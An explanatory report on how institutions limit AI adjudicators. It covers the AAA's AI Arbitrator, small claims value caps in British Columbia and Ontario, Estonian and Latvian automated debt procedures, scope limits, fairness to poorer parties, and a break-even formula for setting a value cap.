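# Limits on AI adjudicators: value caps, decisions reserved for humans, and delegation in stages

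## What an AI adjudicator is and which limits it works under

In adjudication, a decision-maker settles a dispute, or a claim to a right or payment, by applying rules to evidence, and the decision binds the people concerned. Negotiation and mediation, by contrast, produce no result until the parties agree. Judges, arbitrators, benefits officers and tax officials all adjudicate. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides such disputes or claims, or drafts decisions for a human to approve. Institutions that use one usually restrict it, for example by admitting only small claims, admitting only cases that both sides agree to submit, or requiring a human to sign the final decision.

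A system that only predicts an outcome does not count as an AI adjudicator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, offers one system of each kind. Its Resolution Simulator takes one party's account of a dispute and returns a simulated decision, which that party can use to plan or settle. Its AI Arbitrator is used in a case between two parties, and the case ends in an award. *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, an explanatory article from the association dated June 2026, warns against confusing the two systems.

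### Courts, arbitration and public administration

A court's power comes from the state. Defendants have to answer a claim, the loser can usually appeal, and a judge can order things that no private body can, such as imprisonment. An AI adjudicator in a court would therefore have power over people who never agreed to use it.

In arbitration, two parties agree by contract to send their disputes to a private, neutral third person, the arbitrator, and to accept the resulting decision, called an award. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which governs the practice in the United States, does not clearly define it. Supreme Court precedents describe a written contract, consent and a private neutral, legal scholars told Bloomberg Government for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded the powers granted, engaged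 in misconduct or showed bias, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning, the law professor David Horton explained in the same report. An institution can give a machine a role more easily in arbitration than in court, because the parties can agree to it. However, a mistake in the final award is harder to undo than one in a court ruling, so the limits that apply before the award matter more.

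In administrative decisions, a public agency determines whether someone receives a benefit or a visa, or how much tax they owe. The agency is not a neutral third party, because it also runs the scheme and often pays the money. Applicants cannot take their application elsewhere. Agencies apply one set of rules to many files, which makes automation attractive but also exposes them to correlated error, where one fault produces the same mistake in many cases. Applicants can usually ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal or court, but only if they notice that something went wrong.

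### Decisions that a machine makes, drafts or assists

A machine-made decision takes effect without a human having decided the case. eBay has handled some complaints between buyers and sellers this way for years. When a buyer reports that a parcel never came, the software passes the complaint to the seller and sets a deadline. If the seller can't show a tracking record of delivery, the software can refund the buyer without any employee looking at the file. Its logic is closer to a checklist than to a modern language model. The usual figure for eBay, about 60 million disputes a year, covers far more than these decisions, including many negotiations in which the software only passed offers between buyer and seller until they agreed.

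A machine-assisted decision is one that a human makes after using a machine's summary, advice or draft. For example, an arbitrator might consult an AI-generated timeline of the evidence and then write the award alone. In the most heavily assisted kind, called a machine-drafted decision, the system writes the whole proposed decision and the human approves, edits or rejects it. The AAA's AI Arbitrator works this way. A system that drafts decisions counts as an AI adjudicator, unlike a tool that only summarises.

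The boundary between assisting and deciding is hard to enforce. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, Bloomberg Government reported, so the accusation went unresolved. A Canadian ruling, however, set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Law360 called the ruling apparently novel and asked how anyone could detect such reliance when an award contains no obvious sign of it, such as an invented citation.

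### The kinds of limit

Six kinds of limit recur across the three settings:

- A value cap lets the machine decide only cases in which the sum at stake is below a stated amount, much as small claims courts have a ceiling.
- A scope limit admits only certain types of case, such as disputes between two parties that an adjudicator can decide on documents alone.
- A reserved outcome is a result that only a human may order, such as imprisonment or the refusal of a benefit. Some statutes impose limits of this kind.
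- Consent means that the machine acts only if the people affected have agreed to it.
- Human approval means that nothing takes effect until a person has reviewed the machine's draft and accepted it.
- Appeal gives the losing side a way to take the result to a human afterwards.

None of these limits can replace the others. A value cap bounds the loss in a single case but not the total exposure, which is the sum at stake across all the cases one system decides in a period. If a system decides ten thousand claims of $5,000 each, its total exposure is $50 million, and a correlated error could affect every claim. Consent does not make decisions more accurate, and an appeal helps only those who bring one. Institutions therefore combine several limits and add rules for referral, which means sending a case from the machine to a human because the machine is uncertain or a rule requires it.

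### How a case runs through the AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AAA and its international division launched the AI Arbitrator on November 3, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown described it in *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) as the first tool a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards. The association built it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. Before launch, the association ran over 1,000 simulated cases drawn from completed disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parts, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025).

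The procedure below follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, which took effect on February 18, 2026 and amended the November 2025 version. Each case follows the version in effect on the day it is filed, so a party who files later has to check for a newer one.

The claimant files online, giving a short account of the dispute, the money or other remedy sought, and a copy of the contract's arbitration clause. If the contract has no such clause, both sides must sign an agreement to arbitrate. The claimant also pays $2,500, which covers the association's administration and the human arbitrator's pay. A respondent who brings a counterclaim pays the same. Because the fee is flat, it is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and half of a $5,000 one, so in practice claims below a certain size are not worth bringing.

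The respondent then has ten business days to opt in. If the respondent declines, the association refunds the claimant's fee. If the parties had already agreed to AAA arbitration, the case then moves to the ordinary process with a human arbitrator. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory only. Neither side may then cite it as evidence in other proceedings, and no court may enter it as a judgment unless both sides agree otherwise. In its July 2026 *Release Notes*, the association reported fixing a fault that had made filings default to a binding award. Users now have to select the type of award themselves.

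The parties then file written submissions: the claimant's case, the respondent's answer, the claimant's reply and, if there is a counterclaim, a final reply from the respondent. Each party has ten business days per document and may ask for one extension of five business days at each stage. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. There are no witnesses, which, as Mayer Brown pointed out, excludes every case that depends on whether a witness is credible.

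The system then summarises the claims, evidence and legal authority, and the parties comment on the summaries. The association's president, Bridget Mary McCormack, told LawNext that this step answers a common complaint that the decision-maker never understood the losing side's argument. According to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties do not see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can therefore correct misreadings of their case but not errors in the system's reasoning.

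After the parties comment, the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The award can include damages, attorney's fees and a division of the costs. The system also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, in what LawNext described as a round-robin. The arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest, and a party may object on grounds such as bias. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the comment deadline. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

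The association is not quite consistent about who decides. Under the rules, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", but according to the product page, a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Diana Didia, the association's chief technology officer, told LawNext that the AI issues an award but "the human is validating it and the human is signing". In this report's terms, the decision is machine-drafted. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award from "pure AI", with no human signing off, might not be enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act. Whether five days of review give the human arbitrator real control over the draft depends on how people behave when they receive a finished text from a machine.

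It also depends on what the arbitrator sees, because the arbitrator is there to catch the system's mistakes but works partly from screens that the system fills in. The July release notes list a fix for a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before completing the required feedback on key issues. One of the faults still open at that date could make the case overview wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. The association asked users who had this problem to get in touch so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything relevant.

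A case can leave the process if the parties agree to remove it, if it turns out to involve more than two parties, or if the association determines that it does not fit the platform. The platform's software also imposes limits that are not in the rules. The February text of the rules lets claimants ask for remedies other than money, but by July the platform accepted only monetary claims and offered no binding arbitration in California.

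Of the six kinds of limit, appeal is the weakest here. The losing party has little recourse beyond the narrow statutory grounds for going to court, unless both sides have adopted the association's optional appellate rules. Under those rules, a panel of three arbitrators can review the award for certain errors of law or fact, as the law firm Hinckley Allen noted in *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution*.

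### Whether the AI Arbitrator has a value cap

The law firm Hinckley Allen, writing before the summer of 2026, put the ceiling at $25,000 and said the association meant to raise it. Around the time of the launch, *AI as arbitrator for certain low-value construction disputes at AAA-ICDR*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, more cautiously described the tool as "potentially limited" to cases of $25,000 or less under the association's construction rules.

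The association's own documents contain no such number. The November 2025 and February 2026 rules both apply to "all two-party disputes" on the platform and state no maximum. The product page and the question-and-answer page published before the launch, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, don't state one either. But in its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association promised to move on to "higher value claims" after the pilot, which implies that the pilot excluded them. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing that quotes the association's vice president in charge of the tool, also described it as open only to "low value" cases, without giving an amount.

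The $25,000 figure probably comes from older rules. Farrell, a construction lawyer at Smith Currie Oles, explained that the association's fast-track procedures for construction cases provide for arbitration on documents alone when no claim exceeds $25,000, excluding interest and attorneys' fees. If the AI Arbitrator started with the cases that those procedures already sent to documents-only arbitration, their limit would have applied without a separate rule. That would explain A&O Shearman's wording, but it is an inference. The association could also enforce an unwritten cap through its power to remove cases that do not fit the platform.

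An unwritten cap creates a practical problem for the parties. Hinckley Allen gave the example of a contract that sends "all" disputes to the AI Arbitrator, followed by a dispute too large for the association to accept. Unless the contract names a fallback, the parties then also have a dispute about where to take the case. Outside auditors also cannot test compliance with a cap that the institution has not published.

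### Extension to commercial cases, use and claimed savings

At launch the AI Arbitrator took only construction cases, and it was still confined to them in mid-May 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Didia had told LawNext that disputes between healthcare providers and insurers would come next, but the association added commercial cases instead. The product page now offers the tool for two-party, documents-only cases in construction and commercial disputes. In the launch announcement the association also mentioned multi-party and cross-border cases as later phases, to follow "thoughtful design and testing", but it did not say what test result would justify each step.

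The first extension could not have relied on much evidence from real cases. Quinn Emanuel reported that as of March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards, in part because both parties have to agree to use it. The product page gives neither the number of cases nor the overturn rate (the share of drafts that the human arbitrators changed), although Hinckley Allen wrote that the association monitors where they step in. The firm also reported a target that the draft should match what a human arbitrator would have decided in 75 to 85 percent of cases. A system that met this target would still differ from the human result in 15 to 25 percent of cases, though this is not an error rate, since two human arbitrators given the same file may also disagree.

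The evidence for the claimed savings is similarly thin. In September 2025, McCormack projected savings of 30 to 50 percent in cost and 25 to 30 percent in time. By October, the association was citing "early testing" that showed savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. The product page now advertises 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time for both commercial and construction cases, though answers further down the page tie the early results to construction alone. The October figures predate the launch, so they cannot come from live disputes, and the later figures are nearly the same.

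The association also told Akin Gump that a typical low-value case, which usually takes 60 to 75 days, would take only 30 to 45. That is a cut of 40 to 50 percent, about double the saving it advertises. The shorter period is hard to reach under the association's own timetable. Counting from the respondent's agreement, three submissions and the award can take 35 business days, or seven weeks, not counting the time parties spend commenting on the summaries. Parties who use all the time allowed will not get an award within 45 days, but those who file early can finish sooner because each deadline now runs from the date the previous stage actually ended.

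## Limits by sum in dispute and by type of case

Small claims courts have long capped the value of the claims they hear, so that modest disputes can go through a quicker and simpler procedure than the ordinary courts offer. A value cap on an AI adjudicator is a new use of the same device. The experience of small claims courts is useful because a cap can't be applied until someone decides what counts towards it and who calculates the total.

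### Small claims ceilings in British Columbia and Ontario

The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) in the Canadian province of British Columbia has several ceilings within one institution. People file online, use free software that explains the law, and negotiate on a secure platform. If they can't agree, a case manager tries to help them settle. If that fails too, a tribunal member decides, and the members are human. The tribunal opened in 2016 and took on new kinds of claim one at a time, as the Government of British Columbia's guide *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2023) records. The main ceilings, in Canadian dollars, are these:

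| Start | Type of claim | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Strata (condominium) disputes | None |
| June 2017 | Small claims, such as debts | $5,000 |
| April 2019 | Injury damages from vehicle accidents | $50,000 |
| July 2019 | Disputes within societies and some cooperatives | None |
| March 2026 | Damages for sharing intimate images without consent | $75,000 (previously $5,000) |

These ceilings do not match the difficulty of the claims. The tribunal cannot hear a $6,000 dispute over an unpaid invoice, but it heard and dismissed a condominium owner's claim for exterior repairs costing up to $2.7 million (Guild Yule, *CRT Dismisses Owner's Claim seeking up to a $2.7 Million Exterior Repair*, 2025).

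Shortly before the tribunal began taking small claims in 2017, its chair, Shannon Salter, expected the threshold to rise gradually, the British Columbia Law Institute reported in *Changes coming to Civil Resolution Tribunal and Small Claims Court*. But the Government of British Columbia's *Tribunal Small Claims Regulation* (2018) still set it at $5,000 in January 2026. The tribunal's authority instead expanded to more types of claim. In March 2025, for example, the legislature let it order payment for breaches of a consumer protection law, where previously it could only take that law into account, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal explained in *BC Legislature Expands the CRT's Small Claims Jurisdiction*.

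The Government of British Columbia's *Intimate Image Claims Regulation* (2026) made the one large increase, setting the new limit at $75,000. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it sent a "clear message" that sharing such images is unacceptable, according to CFJC Today's *B.C. hikes damage limit to $75,000* (2026). That reason is unrelated to how well the tribunal decides cases. A limit on a human tribunal can therefore reflect how seriously a government takes a wrong, whereas a cap on an AI adjudicator is meant to limit the loss from a single mistake.

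Ontario has instead raised a single limit on claims in its Small Claims Court, from $25,000 to $35,000 in January 2020. The Government of Ontario's amending regulation, *Small Claims Court Jurisdiction and Appeal Limit* (2025), raised it again to $50,000 from October 1, 2025. If an institution had tied an AI adjudicator's cap to this limit, the 2025 change would have raised the cap by 43 percent without any new evidence about the adjudicator's performance.

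### What counts as the value

Both provinces leave interest and legal costs out of the sum in dispute, so a claim doesn't exceed the limit merely because the case took a long time. The loser may therefore have to pay more than the limit. For example, a $4,900 debt with $1,500 of interest fits under a $5,000 limit, although the debtor owes $6,400. For vehicle accidents, British Columbia counts property damage together with the injury, so a claimant cannot lower the total by leaving out the damage to the car.

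Counterclaims make a value cap harder to apply. Suppose a plumber claims $4,000 for unpaid work and the customer counterclaims $30,000 for a flooded kitchen. If the cap applies only to the plumber's claim, the AI also decides a counterclaim worth far more than the cap. If the cap applies to each claim separately, the AI decides the plumber's claim and a human decides the customer's, and they may disagree about whether the work was defective. If the cap applies to the larger claim or to the sum of the two, the whole case goes to a human. The tribunal's statute, the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012), avoids one version of this problem by allowing someone already facing a claim in court to bring a counterclaim there, even if it would otherwise belong to the tribunal.

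A cap can apply to a remedy other than money only if someone puts a monetary value on it. British Columbia's small claims include demands for the return of personal property, which usually has a market value, but an order that a neighbour stop making noise has none. The tribunal can order people to do things or stop doing them in condominium disputes, which have no cap, so nobody has to value those orders. An institution that wants to cap the claims an AI adjudicator can decide can avoid the problem by admitting only claims for money, as the AAA's platform did by July 2026.

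### Who fixes the value, and when

The claimant first sets the value of the dispute by naming a sum. In British Columbia, the tribunal then checks whether the claim appears to fall within its authority. Even if the claim passes this check, the tribunal can refuse it at any time before its final decision.

For vehicle injuries legally classed as minor, the Act adds a presumption that the damages fall within the limit. A party who disagrees must show a "substantial likelihood" that they will exceed it. If a case manager or the tribunal concludes that the damages will probably exceed the limit, either side can ask to continue in the province's Supreme Court, which is the trial court for larger claims. The parties can also jointly ask for a non-binding estimate of the damages, but they may not show it to the court. A similar rule would suit an AI adjudicator. If a case turns out to exceed the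 cap after it has begun, the human who takes over could start without seeing the machine's draft.

Ontario relies more on penalties at the end of a case. A claimant who deliberately sues in the higher court when the Small Claims Court clearly has jurisdiction should normally recover no legal costs, even after winning. Sweeney (2026), in *Your Client's Simplified Procedure claim is for $50,000.00 or Less*, describes *Blow v. Brethet*, which came to trial four months after an earlier increase in the limit, to $25,000. The plaintiff won $21,218.72 and asked for $64,000 in costs. The judge thought the claim was obviously worth less than $25,000 and awarded $6,000 in costs.

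This kind of penalty is based on the court's award, which is the best available measure of a case's value, but it comes too late to change who decided the case. That is tolerable when a senior judge has heard a small claim but worse when an AI has decided a large one, so an AI adjudicator also needs a check before the decision.

The cap can also change while a case is under way. When Ontario's limit rose, claimants already in the Small Claims Court could ask for more, but they normally had to serve the amended claim at least 30 days before trial, according to Mondaq's *New Ontario Small Claims Court Monetary Limit*. Claimants in the higher court could move down to the Small Claims Court, but the usual costs award there is 15 percent of the sum claimed, so someone with a $50,000 claim could expect $7,500, regardless of what they had already spent on the fuller procedure. Applying the cap in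 force at filing, as the AAA does with its rules, avoids most disputes over such changes.

### Proportionality

The main justification for all these ceilings is proportionality, the principle that the cost of a procedure should fit what is at stake. *Blow v. Brethet* is an example of disproportionate costs, since the plaintiff claimed costs of three times the damages. Small claims procedures save money by leaving steps out. The CRT, for instance, works with little formality and generally expects people to represent themselves.

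*Using AI to Address Court Delays and Adjudicate Claims*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, argues that expense, speed and complexity should be proportionate to the scale of the case, and that tribunals could start by using AI for routine procedural matters and some minor cases before moving on to harder ones. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would measure scale, and whether AI would suit a badly injured person fighting a large car insurer, but the column doesn't answer either question.

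British Columbia's courts consider more than money when judging the scale of a dispute. The Court of Appeal recognised proportionality in CRT disputes in *Allard v. The Owners* (2019). In a later case, a Supreme Court judge cited proportionality and the tribunal's expertise when sending it a complex dispute over significant damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *1289083 B.C. Ltd. v Owners, Strata Plan BCS3215*. The principle can therefore also support a simple procedure for a large claim, if the added cost of a fuller one would outweigh its benefit.

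Replacing a cheaper human procedure with a machine needs further justification. Small claims are decided by many different people, which limits correlated error, whereas a single machine could repeat the same mistake in many cases. Proportionality supports a cap on the value of each case, because a formula can weigh the cost of a human hearing against the cost of the machine's errors, but it doesn't help set a limit on total exposure across all cases.

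### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of an AI adjudicator with a value cap, never existed. On March 25, 2019, Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* profiled Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, and news sites picked up one part of the article. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* reported that Estonian officials had asked Velsberg to design a "robot judge" for claims of less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* went further, stating that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019.

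In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge "or even an ambition" to do so. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a procedure for collecting debts that the debtor does not contest. About half of Estonia's civil cases went through the department that handles these orders.

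This procedure is much older than the story about a robot judge. Kai Härmand, an Estonian judge, dates it to 2006 in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023). A creditor applies online for up to €8,000, and software prepares an order from the information the parties supply. Staff check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor has properly received the documents, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). The creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. The software does not weigh opposing arguments, and the case leaves the procedure if the debtor raises substantial objections.

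Latvia has since gone further than Estonia. Amendments that its parliament, the Saeima, passed on May 21, 2026, in force from July 1, let courts issue rulings in simple debt cases without a judge assessing each one. *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), by the Saeima's press service, sets out the limits. The debt may not exceed €15,000, documents such as a contract or an invoice must support it, and the procedure excludes joint liability. Debtors have 30 days to object, up from 14, and the court can correct errors on its own initiative or at a party's request. Rulings are automated only in cases where nobody has raised a dispute in time.

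A cap is not enough even for such simple work, as Estonia's experience shows. Its courts stopped processing payday-loan claims through the payment-order procedure, ERR News reported in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. In consumer credit cases the court must check whether the lender lent responsibly, but the procedure has no stage for examining evidence. "We're just creating more debtors," said Härmand, who heads the civil division of one of the courts. Kalamees and Sein (2020) had already warned that, for the same reason, sellers could use the procedure to avoid scrutiny of unfair contract terms. All these claims were under the €8,000 cap, so only a limit by type of case could keep them out.

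### What each scope limit removes

A scope limit makes the machine's task easier by removing some of the work adjudicators ordinarily do. If cases are restricted to two parties, for example, the system doesn't have to divide responsibility among several people. When a builder, an architect and a supplier all blame each other, a finding in favour of one affects the other two. Latvia's exclusion of joint liability removes a similar difficulty.

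Deciding on documents alone fixes the record before the machine starts, so the machine does not have to question anyone or work out what other evidence to ask for. But the record may lack something important. In the payday-loan claims, it lacked evidence of how the lender checked the borrower's finances.

An exclusion for cases that depend on credibility is broader than a documents-only rule. It would reserve for a human a case in which two emails describe the same phone call in incompatible ways, even if there is no testimony. The conflict may appear only after both sides have filed their submissions, so the institution has to apply this limit during the case as well as at the start.

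There is good reason to reserve novel questions of law for courts, even if machines handle them well. A first ruling guides many people who had no part in the dispute, and a court explains itself in public and answers to higher courts. The Civil Resolution Tribunal Act sets a similar limit for human decision-makers. When a court decides whether a claim should stay with the tribunal, it may consider whether the issue is important enough to need a precedent, whether it is too complex, and whether it involves the constitution or human rights law.

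Someone still has to recognise which cases fall outside the limits, and the claimant's description is a poor guide. One condominium owner asked the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) to make the owners' association substantiate or withdraw allegations against her. The tribunal member called this "essentially a defamation claim" and found that it fell outside the CRT's authority over condominium disputes. In another case, about the cost of repairing a retaining wall, the CRT refused to decide because the dispute was too complex and belonged in the Supreme Court.

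Software can miss an unusual case because it has no field for what makes the case unusual. Slides by Pilving, a judge of Estonia's Supreme Court, describe permits that the country's Environmental Board had issued automatically for land in a protected "green network". Nobody had programmed the system to consider the special requirements of such land. The court declared the permits unlawful. It accepted that an agency may automate standard decisions, even those involving some discretion, but required a human official for complex or atypical ones. That rule is sensible, but the system here treated atypical applications as standard, so it would not have referred them to an official.

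### When a small sum hides a large stake

A limit based on the sum in dispute is quick to check and hard to argue with, but it accounts for only the financial stakes of a case.

Verna and George Booth brought a dispute over a sunroom in British Columbia to the CRT, claiming against the strata corporation, the owners' association that ran their building. They asked for $700 for repairs, $300 for costs and $25,000 for "loss of enjoyment of life, threats, abuse and stress", as Macnab (2020) reported in *B.C. Court of Appeal quashes tribunal decision*. The association had insurance that paid for a lawyer, and it asked the tribunal to let the lawyer represent it. The tribunal refused, partly because it saw the case as a common dispute about sunroom maintenance.

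The Court of Appeal set that refusal aside in *The Owners, Strata Plan NW 2575 v. Booth* (2020) and told the tribunal to reconsider the request. In passages quoted in BC Injury Law's *BC Court of Appeal Harshly Criticizes Civil Resolution Tribunal*, Justice Mary Saunders wrote that the tribunal had overlooked the "scale and basis" of the claim. The Booths alleged serious personal wrongdoing, which raised questions about the association's liability for other people's acts, about reputations and possibly about the tribunal's jurisdiction.

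The court found the case legally complex because of the $25,000, not the $700 repair. Anyone who had looked at the total would have suspected that the case was about more than a sunroom. The tribunal went wrong by relying on the type of dispute, which was a worse guide to complexity in this case than the sum.

Lawyers who wrote about the case also described the ceiling differently. According to Slaw's *No Trivial Matter* (2020), the Booths pursued only as much of their claim as the tribunal's monetary limit allowed. BC Injury Law contrasted the $25,000 with the $5,000 limit for small claims. Under the Act, condominium claims have no limit, and a claim that fits both the small claims and condominium categories counts as a condominium claim. An AI adjudicator with a different cap for each type of case would have to classify a mixed claim like this one before applying a cap.

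In other cases, the sum understates what is at stake. A tenant who owes $1,800 in rent may lose a home over it. The British Columbia statute addresses this kind of problem by setting limits based on the consequence. The tribunal can hear a condominium money claim of any size, but it cannot order the sale of someone's flat, even to collect a small debt. It also cannot hear libel or slander as a small claim at any value, since the harm to a person's reputation may far exceed the damages they ask for.

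Test cases are another exception. If a bank charges a customer a questionable $40 fee, the dispute is worth $40. But if the bank charged a million customers the same fee, the first ruling may decide what happens to $40 million. A cap applied to each case separately would send that ruling to the AI adjudicator.

### Claims split or trimmed to fit

A cap also changes how people present their claims. British Columbia openly allows claimants to reduce a claim to fit the small claims limit. *Big News for Small Claims*, by Lerners, explains that people in Ontario with larger claims could stay in the Small Claims Court by waiving the excess. This can be a reasonable bargain, since someone owed $7,000 who asks for $5,000 gives up $2,000 for a faster and cheaper decision. The opponent benefits from the lower sum but did not choose the procedure.

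Splitting a claim is worse, because the claimant gives up nothing. A supplier with €40,000 in unpaid invoices could file three claims of about €13,300, each under a €15,000 cap. If the invoices all arise from one contract with a disputed clause, the machine would decide a €40,000 question three times, possibly with the same error in every ruling. The obvious fix is to apply the cap to the total of all claims between the same parties that arise from the same contract or event. The rules need to be exact, because some splitting is legitimate. British Columbia expressly permits more than one tribunal proceeding about a single accident, for example to settle entitlement to insurance benefits separately from damages.

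People can also inflate a claim to avoid an AI adjudicator. A company that prefers a slow and expensive court, perhaps because its opponent cannot afford one, has a reason to add a doubtful category of loss. Ontario's costs penalties discourage this, as does a British Columbia rule that limits the legal costs claimants can recover if they take an accident claim to the Supreme Court and are awarded less than the tribunal's limit. An institution can detect either tactic only by looking for patterns across many filings, because each claim may look normal alone.

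### Whether caps send poorer people to machines

A single cap is likely to leave more of poor people's disputes to AI, because they are more often about small sums, such as a deposit, a loan or a few weeks' wages. Wealthy people's disputes more often exceed the cap and so reach a human judge. The result could be two systems of justice, with no way for poor people to have a human judge decide their cases. The same sum also matters more to a poorer person. A dispute over $5,000 involves a fifth of a year's income for someone who earns $25,000, but a fiftieth for someone who earns $250,000.

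This worry applies well to the Estonian debtors. About a tenth of the country's working-age population struggles with loans, according to ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*. People who received payment orders in payday-loan cases had borrowed small sums at high cost, and the companies suing them filed large numbers of claims.

The usual reply is that many small claims would otherwise get no decision at all, rather than a careful human one. Under Ontario's 15 percent rule, a person who wins $3,000 can normally expect up to $450 towards legal costs, which pays for little of a lawyer's time. A worker who is owed $800 may sensibly give up. If a machine can give that worker a mostly accurate decision at almost no cost, refusing it in the name of equality leaves the worker with no decision.

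This reply is convincing for people who want to bring a claim but much weaker for people who have to defend one. A cheap procedure also lets lenders and landlords pursue debts they would otherwise have written off, and those debtors would have been better off with no decision. The same cap can therefore help poorer claimants and hurt poorer defendants, so it matters who files most of the cases. Institutions can usually check this in their own filing records.

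The cap could instead depend on income. At, say, 5 percent of the poorer party's annual income, it would be $1,250 for the person earning $25,000. The institution would have to verify incomes and would need a separate rule for companies. A more basic problem is that a lower cap sends more of poorer people's claims to the human procedure, which they could not afford. Unless that procedure becomes cheaper for them, claims will again go undecided.

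Another option is to keep one cap but exclude types of case where a small sum does the most damage to people with little money, such as consumer credit and rent arrears. Estonia's courts in effect did this when they stopped taking payday-loan claims. This approach requires no income checks, and it puts the extra cost of the fuller procedure on the lender, who has to decide whether the debt is worth pursuing.

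## Calculating a value cap from error rates and costs

An institution can calculate a value cap if it knows what a human decision costs and has measured how often its AI adjudicator and its human adjudicators make mistakes. A legislature can also set a cap without this calculation, choosing $5,000, for example, because the figure seems about right.

The method comes from the economic analysis of law. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, treated the purpose of procedure as minimizing the sum of direct costs and error costs. Direct costs are the time of judges, lawyers and parties, plus the upkeep of courthouses and offices. Error costs are the harm from wrong decisions, which Posner calculated as the probability of an error multiplied by the cost of that error. On this view, another dollar spent on procedure is worthwhile only if it prevents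 at least a dollar of error costs.

Posner argued that wrong awards harm society, even though one party gains what the other loses, because mistakes change how people behave before any dispute arises. Suppose a company could prevent injuries to strangers by buying safety equipment. If courts wrongly let it off in a fifth of cases, it has less reason to buy the equipment, and more people get hurt.

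The size of this effect varies. Kaplow (1994), in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication*, analyzed the economics of it at length, and Kaplow (1998), in *Accuracy in Adjudication*, observed that earlier work had largely taken the value of accuracy for granted, although it differs greatly between contexts. That value is sometimes close to zero. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argued that measuring harm precisely can't influence people who did not know, when they chose their precautions, how much harm they might cause. A driver deciding whether to slow down can't tell whether a collision would break a pedestrian's wrist or hip, so valuing the injury exactly afterwards does little to make drivers more careful, though it may still matter a great deal to the pedestrian.

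### The legal counterpart: Mathews v. Eldridge

A similar test in American constitutional law comes from a dispute about disability benefits. Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and the payments stopped. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but that took more than a year. He argued that the government owed him a hearing before it cut off the money. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 1976.

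The Court's opinion, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of losing it by mistake under the existing procedure, how far additional procedure would reduce that risk, and what the additional procedure would cost the government. Putting numbers on these factors gives Posner's comparison. Posner had used the same kind of example three years earlier, when he asked whether someone facing deportation or the loss of a licence should get a trial-type hearing.

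The Court did not put numbers on its test, however, and it said that financial cost alone is not decisive. It also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials running the programme. The test limits what a government may do to people, so it would apply to a benefits agency that used an AI adjudicator but not to two companies that had chosen one by contract.

The opinion also shows how hard it is to find the error rate. The parties' figures for how often reviewers reversed the agency ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions. Neither figure is an error rate, because most people who lose don't appeal. Those who did could also submit new evidence, so a reviewer might reverse a decision that had been right on the original file. An institution that took its machine's error rate from appeals would have the same problem.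 It needs qualified people to work out the right answer independently in a sample of cases.

### The break-even cap

A cap marks the sum at which a human decision becomes worth its extra cost. The calculation needs one more quantity, the harm factor, which is the harm in dollars that results from each dollar awarded to the wrong side. The total cost of deciding a case is then:

- with a human: human cost + (human error rate × harm factor × sum at stake)
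- with a machine: machine cost + (machine error rate × harm factor × sum at stake)

If the machine is cheaper but makes more mistakes, it has the lower total for small sums and the human has the lower total for large ones. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the sum at stake gives:

**Break-even cap = (human cost − machine cost) ÷ (harm factor × (machine error rate − human error rate))**

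The calculations below all use a hypothetical institution where a human decision costs $1,500 and a machine decision costs $100. Humans get 8 percent of cases wrong and the machine gets 12 percent wrong. With a harm factor of 1, the cap is $1,400 divided by 0.04, or $35,000. In a $10,000 case, the human's total is $2,300 and the machine's is $1,300, so the machine should decide. In a $100,000 case, the totals are $9,500 and $12,100, so a human should decide. If each misplaced dollar does three dollars of harm, the cap falls to about $11,700.

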